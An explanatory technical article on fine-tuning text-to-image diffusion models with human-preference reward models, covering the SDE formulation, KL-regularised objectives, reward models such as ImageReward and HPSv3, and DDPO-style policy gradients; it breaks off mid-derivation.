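# Training text-to-image diffusion models on human preferences: reinforcement learning and continuous-time control

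## How diffusion models make images and what preference training changes

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into a picture matching a written prompt, removing a little of the noise in each of many small steps. Developers first train the model on a large collection of captioned images, and it learns to imitate the collection, including its dull and badly framed pictures. Users generally want something better than a typical picture from the internet, so developers add a second stage, preference training, to try to produce it. A separate network, the reward model, scores each image by estimating how much people would like it, and the image model's weights are then adjusted so that its pictures score higher.

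From 2023 on, researchers applied reinforcement learning to this second stage, following its success with language models. Reinforcement learning trains a system on scores for what it produces, without showing it the right answer. The first methods for images treated the denoising steps as a series of separate decisions. Another group of methods treats generation as motion in continuous time and uses tools from control theory. Comparing the two requires some mathematics of how these models make images and a precise statement of the goal of preference training.

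### Adding noise and removing it

A computer stores an image as a long list of numbers, so mixing it with noise is a matter of addition. Let $z$ be an image from the training collection, $\epsilon$ a list of the same length filled with independent Gaussian random numbers, and $t$ a time between 0 and 1. The noisy image at time $t$ is

$$x_t = a_t z + b_t \epsilon ,$$

where the weight $a_t$ on the picture climbs from 0 to 1 while the weight $b_t$ on the noise falls from 1 to 0. At $t=0$ there is only noise, and at $t=1$ the picture is clean. (Many papers count time in the opposite direction.) The simplest choice is $a_t=t$ and $b_t=1-t$. Holderrieth and Erives (2026), in *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models*, give Stable Diffusion 3 as an example of a model trained this way. Large systems usually apply the recipe to a compressed version of the image, which another network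 afterwards expands into pixels, but the equations stay the same.

In each training step, the computer picks an image, a time $t$ and some noise $\epsilon$, and combines them into $x_t$. The network receives only $x_t$ and $t$ and predicts $\epsilon$, and its weights are updated to reduce the squared error. Many combinations of image and noise produce the same $x_t$, so the network cannot predict $\epsilon$ perfectly. The prediction that minimizes the expected squared error is the average of $\epsilon$ over those combinations. Near $t=0$, almost any image could have produced $x_t$, so the image implied by the predicted noise is blurry. As $t$ grows, fewer images are plausible and the implied image becomes sharper.

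*Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) gives a formula for the best guess of the clean image when the training set is finite. It is a weighted average of the training images, with most of the weight on those nearest to the noisy input. A network that matched this formula exactly would only reproduce its training images, and real networks make new ones because they don't fit it perfectly.

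The average noise has a second meaning, which most of the theory relies on. Write $p_t(x)$ for the probability density of noisy images at time $t$. The score function is the gradient of its logarithm,

$$s(x,t) = \nabla_x \log p_t(x) = -\frac{\mathbb{E}[\epsilon \mid x_t = x]}{b_t} .$$

The score points in the direction in which the likelihood of a noisy image increases fastest. By the second equality, a network trained to predict noise also learns the score, up to a known factor. This score is unrelated to the score that a reward model gives a finished picture.

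The image network also takes the prompt as input, in the form of vectors from a text encoder that is usually trained beforehand and left unchanged. The network learns from pairs of images and captions. Everything above then holds for each prompt separately, so each prompt has its own distribution of noisy images at every time, its own score, and its own distribution of finished images.

On its own this tends to give pictures that follow the prompt too loosely, so developers exaggerate the prompt's influence with classifier-free guidance. They blank out the prompt in some training cases so that one network learns to predict both with and without it. During generation, they start from the prediction without the prompt and move past the prediction with it, scaling the difference between the two by a factor $w$ greater than 1. Holderrieth and Erives say that almost all AI-generated pictures rely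 heavily on guidance with $w$ of at least 4. Even without preference training, guided pictures no longer follow the distribution that training aimed at, which is why Holderrieth and Erives call guidance a heuristic.

### From small steps to a differential equation

Generation starts from pure noise and uses the score to work towards a picture. In DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic models), the 2020 method on which much of the later work builds, one step takes the current image $x_k$ to

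$$x_{k+1} = \frac{x_k + \beta_k\, s(x_k,k)}{\sqrt{1-\beta_k}} + \sqrt{\beta_k}\,\epsilon_k ,$$

where $\beta_k$ is a small number fixed in advance and $\epsilon_k$ is fresh Gaussian noise. So each step moves the image towards likelier images and then shakes it slightly. For small $\beta_k$ the factor $1/\sqrt{1-\beta_k}$ is close to $1+\beta_k/2$, and to first order the step becomes

$$x_{k+1}-x_k \approx \tfrac12\beta_k x_k + \beta_k\, s(x_k,k) + \sqrt{\beta_k}\,\epsilon_k .$$

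Now let the steps become shorter and more numerous, with $\beta_k = \beta(t)h$ for a step of length $h$. The steady part of each step shrinks like $h$ and the random part like $\sqrt h$. That is exactly how a stochastic differential equation (SDE) behaves, and in the limit the steps trace out

$$dX_t = \left[\tfrac12\beta(t)X_t + \beta(t)\,s(X_t,t)\right]dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\;dW_t .$$

Here $W_t$ is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose change over a time $h$ is Gaussian with variance $h$. The bracketed term is the drift, the average direction of motion, and the factor in front of $dW_t$ is the noise level. This formulation comes from Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*. They started from the SDE that gradually destroys an image and applied a 1982 theorem by Brian Anderson, which shows that the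 time-reversed process is also an SDE and that the score is the only new quantity in its drift.

A computer can only follow such an equation in steps. At each step, the standard Euler–Maruyama method moves the sample by the drift times the step length $h$, then adds Gaussian noise of size $\sqrt h$ times the noise level. Shorter steps follow the equation more closely, but each step requires a run of the network. The number of steps needed depends a good deal on the equation and the solver. Song and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). Going from 1,000 to 2,000 steps left the DDPM sampler's distance unchanged at 3.24. For a noise-free sampler applied to another type of diffusion model, the distance fell from 15.41 to 10.54. Later solvers need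 far fewer network evaluations, and Mirafzali and Marinescu cite one that matches 1,000-step DDPM sampling with 50 to 80.

Flow models do without the shaking. After the random start a flow model moves each point along a learned velocity field $v$,

$$dX_t = v(X_t,t)\,dt ,$$

which is an ordinary differential equation (ODE): the starting noise fixes the whole path. Training is again a guessing exercise. With $a_t=t$ and $b_t=1-t$, the noisy image travels from $\epsilon$ to $z$ in a straight line at velocity $z-\epsilon$, and the network learns the average of $z-\epsilon$ given $x_t$. A little algebra connects this to the score:

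$$v(x,t) = \frac{x + (1-t)\,s(x,t)}{t} .$$

Anyone who has trained a flow model therefore has its score too, and the reverse holds as well. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, use this to write both families as a single generating SDE, which amounts to

$$dX_t = \left[v(X_t,t) + \tfrac12\sigma(t)^2 s(X_t,t)\right]dt + \sigma(t)\,dW_t .$$

Setting $\sigma=0$ gives the flow model, and $\sigma(t)^2=\beta(t)$ gives DDPM.

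Whatever noise level $\sigma(t)$ one chooses in this equation, $X_t$ has distribution $p_t$ at every time $t$, so the finished pictures have the same distribution too. This matters a great deal for preference training. The property holds because the noise and the extra drift have opposite effects on the density. The noise spreads the density out, changing it at a rate $\tfrac12\sigma^2\Delta p_t$, where $\Delta$ is the sum of second derivatives. The extra drift pushes probability back towards more likely images, changing the density at a rate $-\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla\!\cdot(p_t\nabla\log p_t)$. Since $p_t\nabla\log p_t=\nabla p_t$, this rate equals $-\tfrac12\sigma^2\Delta p_t$, and the two effects add up to zero.

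The paths can still differ completely. Take "images" made of a single number, a training collection that follows a standard Gaussian, and weights with $a_t^2+b_t^2=1$. Every $p_t$ is then the same standard Gaussian, the score is $-x$ and the velocity is zero. With $\sigma=0$, the finished number equals the starting one. With $\sigma^2=2$, the equation becomes $dX_t=-X_t\,dt+\sqrt2\,dW_t$, and the correlation between start and finish drops to $e^{-1}$, about 0.37. With $\sigma^2=8$, it is about 0.02. All three settings produce the same distribution of finished numbers, but the starting noise fully determines the result when $\sigma=0$ and has almost no effect on it when $\sigma^2=8$. This difference hardly matters for ordinary image generation, but it matters a lot when steering the process towards a reward, because a penalty on changes to the path cannot act on what the starting noise has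 already determined.

The equivalence is exact only for a perfect network and infinitely short steps. In practice, as Mirafzali and Marinescu explain, adding fresh noise damps the network's errors but requires shorter steps than noise-free sampling, which carries the errors along. Noise also matters in training because several reinforcement-learning methods need the probability density of each step. A noisy step is drawn from a Gaussian, whose density has a known formula, but a pure flow model provides no such density.

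### The aim of preference training

Ordinary fine-tuning continues the original training on a new set of pictures, so someone has to find pictures that are already good. Preference training needs only a reward $r(x)$ for each finished picture $x$. A reward model trained on people's choices between images computes this reward. The image model generates its own pictures, and training uses their rewards to adjust the model so that it produces higher-reward pictures.

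Maximising the reward alone would be a mistake, for reasons that come out below, and most formulations add a charge for moving away from the pretrained model. Write $p_{\text{pre}}$ for the distribution of pictures that the pretrained model makes for some prompt, and $p$ for the distribution after training. The usual objective, in the form that Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*, give it, is to maximise

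$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\!\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x)}\right].$$

The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the trained model generates more pictures that the pretrained model rarely made. The weight $\alpha>0$ sets the strength of the penalty.

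One can solve this exactly, on paper at least. Put everything under a single expectation:

$$J(p) = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\!\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{pre}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\alpha}}{p(x)}\right].$$

The numerator is nearly a probability distribution and lacks only a normalising constant. Call that constant $Z=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{pre}}}[e^{r(x)/\alpha}]$ and define

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{pre}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\alpha} .$$

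Substituting gives

$$J(p) = \alpha\log Z - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*) .$$

The first term does not depend on $p$. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $p=p^*$, so $p^*$ is the unique optimum. It is called the tilted distribution, and it is the pretrained distribution with each picture reweighted by the exponential of its reward. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) contains the same argument for diffusion models, with $\alpha$ set to 1.

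The formula is easiest to read as a statement about odds. For any two pictures $x$ and $y$,

$$\frac{p^*(x)}{p^*(y)} = \frac{p_{\text{pre}}(x)}{p_{\text{pre}}(y)}\;e^{(r(x)-r(y))/\alpha} .$$

Only differences in reward matter, so adding five points to every picture's reward changes nothing. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving $\alpha$, so Domingo-Enrich and colleagues can leave $\alpha$ out and use the scale of $r$ instead. For the same reason, a value of $\alpha$ means very little without the scale of the reward. A picture that the pretrained model would never make keeps probability zero, however high its reward.

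### Plain and glossy pictures

Suppose a pretrained model makes plain pictures 90% of the time and glossy ones 10% of the time for some prompt, and the reward model scores every plain picture 0 and every glossy one 2. With $\alpha=1$, the tilt multiplies the weight of the glossy pictures by $e^2\approx7.39$. Their weight becomes 0.739, while that of the plain ones stays at 0.9, so the glossy share is $0.739/1.639$, or about 45%. With $\alpha=0.5$, the factor is $e^4\approx54.6$ and the share is about 86%. The table adds two more values of $\alpha$ and the chance that two pictures made independently for the prompt differ in style, a crude measure of variety.

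| Penalty weight α | Share of glossy pictures | Mean reward | KL from pretrained model | Chance that two pictures differ in style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 10% | 0.20 | 0 | 18% |
| 2 | 23% | 0.46 | 0.07 | 36% |
| 1 | 45% | 0.90 | 0.41 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 1.72 | 1.58 | 24% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 1.99 | 2.28 | 0.6% |

Plain pictures disappear steadily as the penalty weakens. Variety rises at first, because the pretrained model's mix was lopsided and a mild tilt evens it out, but it drops fast below $\alpha=1$. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.25 adds only 0.27 to the mean reward and removes nearly all the remaining plain pictures, a loss that can't be seen from the reward alone.

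The tilted distribution is the correct answer to the stated problem, so none of this is a fault in the training. At small $\alpha$, that answer has little variety in it. With no penalty at all, the best policy is to make glossy pictures every time, even if they scored 0.01 instead of 2. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that, in reinforcement learning generally, maximising expected reward itself pushes towards a single kind of output, and a KL penalty only counteracts this push, with a strength that somebody has to tune.

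For real images, the penalty that training can apply also differs from the one in the formula. The probability that a diffusion model assigns to a finished picture is hard to compute, so most methods compare the two models step by step and add up the differences. When both models take Gaussian steps with the same noise, each step contributes the squared distance between the two predicted means, divided by twice the variance of the noise. The total is the KL divergence between whole paths from noise to picture. It is never smaller than the divergence between the finished pictures, and it may be larger because two models can produce the same pictures through different intermediate steps.

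Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, object to the usual penalty on these grounds. They keep it for stability and add a term that acts directly on the generated images. On a medium-sized Stable Diffusion 3.5 model, with rewards for following the prompt and for rendering text, this gave up to 29% more diversity than KL-penalised baselines at the same reward. Those rewards measure correctness more than taste, so the figure may not hold for preference training. The result does suggest that training with the standard penalty loses more variety than is necessary to reach a given reward.

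### When the reward is wrong

So far we have assumed that the reward is correct. Over-optimisation means continuing to train when the learned reward still rises but image quality or variety, judged independently of that reward, falls. Many papers call this reward hacking or reward collapse.

Uehara and colleagues trace the problem to the reward model's training data, which is a finite set of rated images. With enough rated images, the model's average error is small on similar images, but there is no such guarantee for others. Training with $\alpha=0$ searches for the highest reward among all possible arrays of pixels, and the result may well be unlike any image that people rated. As $\alpha$ approaches zero but stays positive, the tilted distribution instead concentrates on the highest-reward image among those the pretrained model could make. The penalty thus keeps the search among images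 that the reward model is more likely to score accurately.

It does nothing about errors inside that region. Suppose people like plain and glossy pictures equally, and the reward model's two points for gloss are a mistake. The ideal result at $\alpha=0.5$ is still 86% glossy. The measured reward rises from 0.20 to 1.72, but people notice no improvement and eventually miss the plain pictures. A larger $\alpha$ would limit the damage, but it would limit the gains from a correct reward just as much, and the reward model's output can't be used to tell whether the reward is correct.

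### Cost and continuous time

The formula for the tilted distribution defines a target but does not provide a way to draw images from it. Preference training methods differ in how they move a model towards that target and in how many images, human judgements and hours of training they need. Sample efficiency is measured by the number of images a method must generate and score to reach a given reward. Each score takes a lot of computation because the reward arrives only when an image is finished: with 50 steps and guidance, which takes two predictions per step, a single score requires 100 runs of the network. Human judgements are counted separately, since they are used to train the reward model. Training time is a third measure, and it need not follow the other two. It can differ greatly between methods; Passaro and colleagues report training 36 to 41 times faster than Flow-GRPO, a method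 that learns from the individual steps of a flow model.

Discrete-time and continuous-time methods both take finite steps on a computer, but they introduce those steps at different points. A discrete-time method fixes the steps first and derives its training rule for that chain, while a continuous-time method derives the rule for the SDE and then divides time into steps. The continuous-time approach can use a well-developed theory of how best to steer a random process, and in principle its rule does not depend on the number of steps. But the rule is exact only in the limit of infinitely small steps, so using finite steps introduces an error, and a chain of 50 steps may be some way from that limit. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues write that methods inspired by continuous time tended to do better in their experiments. Attributing such a result to continuous time itself would require changing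 only the treatment of time while keeping the reward, the strength of the penalty and the number of generated images fixed.

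## Learning a reward from people's choices: ImageReward and its successors

Nobody can write down a formula for how much people will like a picture, so developers learn the reward from comparisons. They show people images made for the same prompt, record which ones people prefer, and train a network to predict these choices. The reward $r(x,c)$ now depends on the prompt $c$ as well as the image $x$. A few methods, such as Diffusion-DPO, skip the reward model and train the image model directly on the choices.

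*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early and widely used reward model of this kind, along with a training method called ReFL. The researchers started from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts written by real users and the images generated from them. They used an algorithm that favours variety to pick 10,000 prompts, each with 4 to 9 images. The annotators came from a professional annotation company, and nearly all had a college education. The researchers hired only those whose test answers agreed well enough with the researchers' answers and with other annotators'.

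For each prompt, an annotator rated every image from 1 to 7 on how well it matched the prompt, on fidelity (for example, a unicorn should have one horn), and overall. The annotator then sorted the images into five slots from best to worst, with at most two images per slot. Two months of annotation produced valid rankings for 8,878 prompts, which yield 136,892 pairs.

People often disagree about such pairs. When Xu and colleagues tested this on 778 pairs from 40 other prompts, two annotators agreed 65.3% of the time on average, and two researchers agreed 71.2% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

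### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, Xu and colleagues used a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one image to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(x \succ y \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x,c)-r(y,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}} .$$

Suppose one image scores 1.2 and another 0.4. The difference is 0.8 and $\sigma(0.8)\approx0.69$, so the model predicts that 69% of people would choose the first image. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

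Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With $x_w$ for the image that the annotator preferred and $x_l$ for the other, the loss is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x_w,c)-r(x_l,c)\big)\big] .$$

In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the annotator picks the first image and 1.17 if the annotator picks the second. Training on either choice raises the preferred image's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to the model's probability for the opposite choice, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. If 69% of people pick the first image, these changes cancel on average and the difference in scores stays at 0.8. In general, given enough data and a flexible enough network, the difference settles at $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of people who choose the first image.

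The score reflects how many people prefer an image, not how strongly. If everybody finds one picture very slightly better than another, the difference between the two pictures' scores grows without limit. The choices also determine the scores for each prompt only up to a constant, because adding the same number to all of them does not change the loss. A score of 1 for a portrait therefore need not mean the same as a score of 1 for a landscape. These constants do not affect the tilted distribution.

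ImageReward adds a small network to BLIP, an existing model that relates images to text, to turn BLIP's output into a single score. The model started to overfit quickly, and Xu and colleagues got the best results by freezing 70% of its layers. On 6,399 image pairs from 466 unseen prompts, ImageReward gave the higher score to the image the annotator preferred 65.14% of the time. The figure was 57.76% for BLIP without training on preferences and 54.82% for CLIP, another network that measures how well an image matches a text. Accuracy rose only slowly with more data, since training on 1,000 prompts already gave 63.07%.

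An accuracy of 65% should be judged against the disagreement between annotators, which limits what any model could achieve. If a share $p$ of annotators prefers the first image of a pair, two of them agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. A perfect predictor would pick the majority's favourite and match a random annotator with probability $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is larger. With an average agreement of 65.3%, the best possible accuracy is between 65.3%, if annotators are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 77.7%, if they split in the same proportion on every pair. ImageReward could therefore be close to the best possible accuracy or about twelve points below it. The calculation is only rough, since Xu and colleagues took the test prompts from annotators who agreed best with the researchers.

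### PickScore and the HPS series

For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected choices from people who wanted the images for themselves. A user of their public website types a prompt, sees two images and picks one or declares a tie. The site replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user chooses again. The training set contains 583,747 such comparisons from 4,375 users.

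The reward model trained on them, PickScore, is a version of CLIP. It converts the prompt and the image into two vectors and multiplies their inner product by a learned scale. The loss is the one above, except that a tie counts as half a win for each image. Training took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, against 68.0% for friends and colleagues of the researchers. Random guessing would score 56.8%, because a tie earns half a point. Kirstain and colleagues call the result superhuman, but they point out that their human judges did not know what the user had in mind. A prompt often describes only part of the picture somebody wants, and an outside annotator has no other information about what that person wanted.

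The HPS series began with *Human Preference Score* (2023), which fine-tuned CLIP on users' picks from small sets of images. *Human Preference Score v2* (HPSv2; Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) returned to paid annotators, collecting 798,090 choices from 57 contractors. The images came from nine generators and a collection of photographs. ChatGPT rewrote the DiffusionDB prompts to remove stock style words, because about 15% of the originals name the same artist, Greg Rutkowski.

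HPSv2 reached 83.3% accuracy on its own test set but only 65.7% on ImageReward's. Much of this gap arises because the HPSv2 test set pairs weak generators with strong ones, and those pairs are easy to judge. Annotators agreed on 93.1% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, an early diffusion model, but on only 65.2% of comparisons between two versions of Stable Diffusion. Preference training compares images that a single model made for the same prompt, so the lower figures are a better guide to how a reward model performs there.

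### Vision-language models as judges

Most reward models from 2025 and 2026 start from vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses Qwen2-VL with 7 billion parameters and 1.17 million comparisons. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair, except in the part of the data that records Midjourney users' choices. The network outputs a mean and a spread for each image's score, and the loss averages the Bradley–Terry probability over both images' possible scores.

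Ma and colleagues measured the main models on four test sets. The figures are percentages of pairs on which the model agreed with people.

| Reward model | Starting network | ImageReward test set | Pick-a-Pic test set | HPSv2 test set | HPSv3 test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP alone) | CLIP | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | CLIP | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
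| HPSv2 | CLIP | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

HPSv3 leads in every column here, but its margin varies widely. The margin is largest on HPSv3's own test set, which most closely resembles its training data. On ImageReward's pairs, HPSv3 scores 66.8%, less than two points above a model from 2023. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a newer group of models in November 2026, and 66.8% was still the highest score on those pairs.

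A good part of HPSv3's gains seems to come from model size. Trained on the same data, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL did worse than CLIP on three of the four test sets. Modelling the spread of scores added 2.2 points on Pick-a-Pic and less than one point on the others.

*Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) introduces UnifiedReward, which outputs its judgments as text. It can rate one image or pick the better of two, and it was trained on about 236,000 examples that also include videos and questions about pictures. On image pairs from the GenAI-Bench benchmark, excluding ties, it scored 70.9%, compared with 68.4% for HPSv2, 67.2% for PickScore and 65.0% for ImageReward. Newer base models raised this to 76.0% and, with 32 billion parameters, 79.0%. *RationalRewards* (2026) reports that, on three benchmarks, its 8-billion-parameter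 model, which reasons before it judges, beats all open models that output only a score.

Comparing two images is easier for these models than scoring one, but most reinforcement learning needs a score for each image. When Su and colleagues had UnifiedReward rate each image separately and compared the ratings, its accuracy on ImageReward's pairs was 60.0%. They suspect that whole-number ratings are too coarse. UnifiedReward-Think, a version trained to reason step by step (*Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, 2025), got 53.6%.

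*Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) instead had such a judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, compare every pair of images in a group, and used each image's win rate as its reward. It asked about each pair in both orders to cancel any bias towards the first image. A group of eight images therefore takes 56 queries, while a model like HPSv3 needs eight runs, one per image.

### What a single score leaves out

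A Bradley–Terry score can represent a split in people's preferences, but training may not preserve that split. Suppose 60% of people prefer glossy pictures to plain ones, so that the score difference is $\log 1.5$, and the pretrained model makes both equally often. Under the tilted distribution, the odds of a glossy picture are $1.5^{1/\alpha}$. At $\alpha=1$, 60% of the model's pictures are glossy, matching the share of people who prefer them. At $\alpha=0.1$, 98% are glossy, so the 40% of people who prefer plain pictures rarely get them.

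Of the pairs that annotators judged, Ma and colleagues trained only on those where confidence in the agreed choice exceeded 95%. This makes the labels cleaner, but the network learns little about questions on which people differ. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) instead fits separate rewards to 631 of the most active Pick-a-Pic users, which is possible because the dataset records who made each choice.

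The score also combines how well a picture fits the prompt with how good it looks, and the balance depends on the annotators' instructions. Xu and colleagues told their annotators that fidelity and harmlessness usually matter more than matching the prompt. Pick-a-Pic users followed their own taste, and PickScore sometimes rates the prettier picture above the one that fits the prompt. According to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), ImageReward gives more weight to the prompt than PickScore does. Anyone who trains a model on one of these scores adopts its trade-off, usually without knowing what it is.

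Su and colleagues separately tested how well reward models match captions to pictures, by giving them one picture with two captions, only one of which was correct. On captions about where objects are, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 scored between 50% and 52%, about the same as guessing. HPSv3 scored 85.9% on these captions, but only 62.7% on one of the counting tests.

Preference training can itself lower a model's accuracy on such caption tests. Su and colleagues trained a small vision-language model on ImageReward's comparisons. Its accuracy on people's choices rose from 55.3% to 66.3%, but its average across all the caption tests fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. They attribute the drop to the fact that the two pictures in an ordinary pair differ in style as well as correctness, so a network can predict many choices from looks alone. Adding about 37,000 pairs, each with one picture and two captions,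 brought the caption average back to 85.3% and left the accuracy on people's choices at 66.3%.

The annotators are also a narrow group. Of HPSv2's 57 annotators, 37 were between 25 and 35 years old and only seven were older. Wu and colleagues list the small number of annotators as a limitation, and also note that their prompts neglect logos and graphic design. ImageReward's annotators read the prompts in machine translation into Chinese, and their instructions on nudity refer to Chinese cultural norms. A model trained on the resulting score will reflect the annotators' tastes wherever people use it, although this doesn't make their judgements wrong.

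Image generators also change faster than the datasets. ImageReward learned from Stable Diffusion images from 2022, and its accuracy falls to 58.6% on HPSv3's test set, which includes newer generators and high-quality photographs. PickScore's accuracy is 14 points lower on HPSv3's test set than on HPSv2's. Harder pairs may explain part of these drops, but CLIP's accuracy of 48.6%, slightly worse than guessing, suggests that older standards of quality do not apply well to the new set.

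### Accuracy on pairs and safety under training

Pair accuracy is an average over pictures that existing models make, so a rare error in the reward model barely affects it, but preference training can magnify that error. Suppose one in a thousand of the pretrained model's pictures has an odd texture, and the reward model scores these pictures 2 points too high, about two standard deviations of ImageReward's scores. All other pictures get the same correct score. Only 0.2% of random pairs contain exactly one textured picture, so the error can lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But at $\alpha=0.2$, the tilt multiplies the weight of the textured pictures by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, which raises their share from 0.1% to 96%.

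Accuracy also depends only on which image scores higher, but the size of the difference affects training. Doubling every score makes the penalty relatively weaker while leaving accuracy unchanged. Methods that follow the reward's gradient also depend on how the score changes when the pixels change slightly, which pair tests do not measure. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) warns that an image model can raise a single score by changing brightness, contrast or saturation while ignoring the prompt.

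Su and colleagues' two reward models, trained with and without the extra caption pairs, allow a direct test because both are 66.3% accurate on ImageReward's pairs. The researchers used each to train a medium-sized Stable Diffusion 3.5 model and ran GenEval, which checks whether pictures contain the requested objects, colours, numbers and positions. With the caption pairs, the GenEval score rose to 61.5% after 50 rounds of training, but without them it fell from about 46% at round 10 to about 39% at round 50. A network that rates only beauty gave both sets of pictures the same average, 6.42, so its ratings would not have revealed the decline.

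When Su and colleagues used the two reward models only to pick the best of several finished pictures, the difference was small and not always consistent. This selection leaves the image model unchanged and optimises the reward much less strongly than training does, so it is a weak test of whether the reward is safe to optimise.

Collecting more votes has not solved this. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a Bradley–Terry reward model with 27 billion parameters on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where users compare the outputs of competing models. When they optimised an image model for its reward alone, the reward kept rising while image quality levelled off and then declined.

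## Treating denoising as a sequence of decisions: DDPO and DPOK

A reward model scores finished pictures, but an image model makes each picture in dozens of steps, and training requires determining how each step should change. Two groups independently applied policy gradients, a standard tool of reinforcement learning, to this problem. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) presented denoising diffusion policy optimization, or DDPO. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) combined much the same method with a KL penalty. Both groups used early versions of Stable Diffusion, which newer image models have since overtaken, but many later methods, including Flow-GRPO, still build on DDPO's formulation.

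### Denoising as a Markov decision process

The natural way to raise a model's average reward is to make high-reward pictures more probable and low-reward pictures less so. This seems to require the probability density that the model assigns to a finished picture. Write $x_0$ for the starting noise, $x_T$ for the picture after $T$ steps, $c$ for the prompt and $\theta$ for the network's weights. The density is

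$$p_\theta(x_T\mid c)=\int p(x_0)\prod_{k=0}^{T-1}p_\theta(x_{k+1}\mid x_k,c)\;dx_0\cdots dx_{T-1} ,$$

an integral over every path that could have ended in this picture. Stable Diffusion v1.4 works on compressed images of 16,384 numbers, so with 50 steps the integral runs over 819,200 dimensions. Nobody can compute it exactly.

A single step is much easier. The network's prediction fixes the mean $\mu_\theta(x_k,k,c)$ of the next image, and the sampler adds Gaussian noise of a known size $\sigma_k$. The log density of the step is therefore

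$$\log p_\theta(x_{k+1}\mid x_k,c) = -\frac{\lVert x_{k+1}-\mu_\theta(x_k,k,c)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_k^2}+\text{const} ,$$

which takes one prediction and a sum of squares.

DDPO and DPOK use this by describing generation as a Markov decision process, in which an agent observes a state, takes an action and moves to a new state that depends only on the current state and the action. Here the state consists of the prompt, the time and the current noisy image, $(c,k,x_k)$. The action is the next, slightly less noisy image $x_{k+1}$, which becomes part of the next state. The reward is $r(x_T,c)$ at the last step and zero at every other step. The policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state, is the image model itself.

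Treating denoising as a Markov decision process is useful because algorithms for such processes need only the probabilities of single actions, which can be calculated with a formula. It does not change how the model makes pictures.

### The policy gradient

The aim is to increase the expected reward $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[r(x_T,c)]$. Let $p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)$ be the density of a whole path from noise to picture. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$ for any positive density,

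$$\nabla_\theta J=\int r(x_T,c)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)\,dx_{0:T}=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x_T,c)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)\big].$$

The path's density is a product, so its logarithm is a sum. The density of the starting noise does not depend on the weights and drops out, which leaves

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_T,c)\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{k+1}\mid x_k,c)\Big].$$

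The gradient no longer contains the difficult integral, so a computer can estimate it by generating some images, evaluating the expression in brackets for each and taking the average. This is the REINFORCE estimator. This method doesn't require differentiating the reward, so the reward can be anything a computer can evaluate, even the size of a file. Fan and colleagues also considered differentiating through the whole chain of steps, but decided against it because it takes a lot of memory and may be numerically unstable.

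With Gaussian steps one can see what the estimator does. If $\epsilon_k$ is the noise that the sampler drew at step $k$, then

$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{k+1}\mid x_k,c)=\frac{1}{\sigma_k}\Big(\frac{\partial\mu_\theta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\epsilon_k .$$

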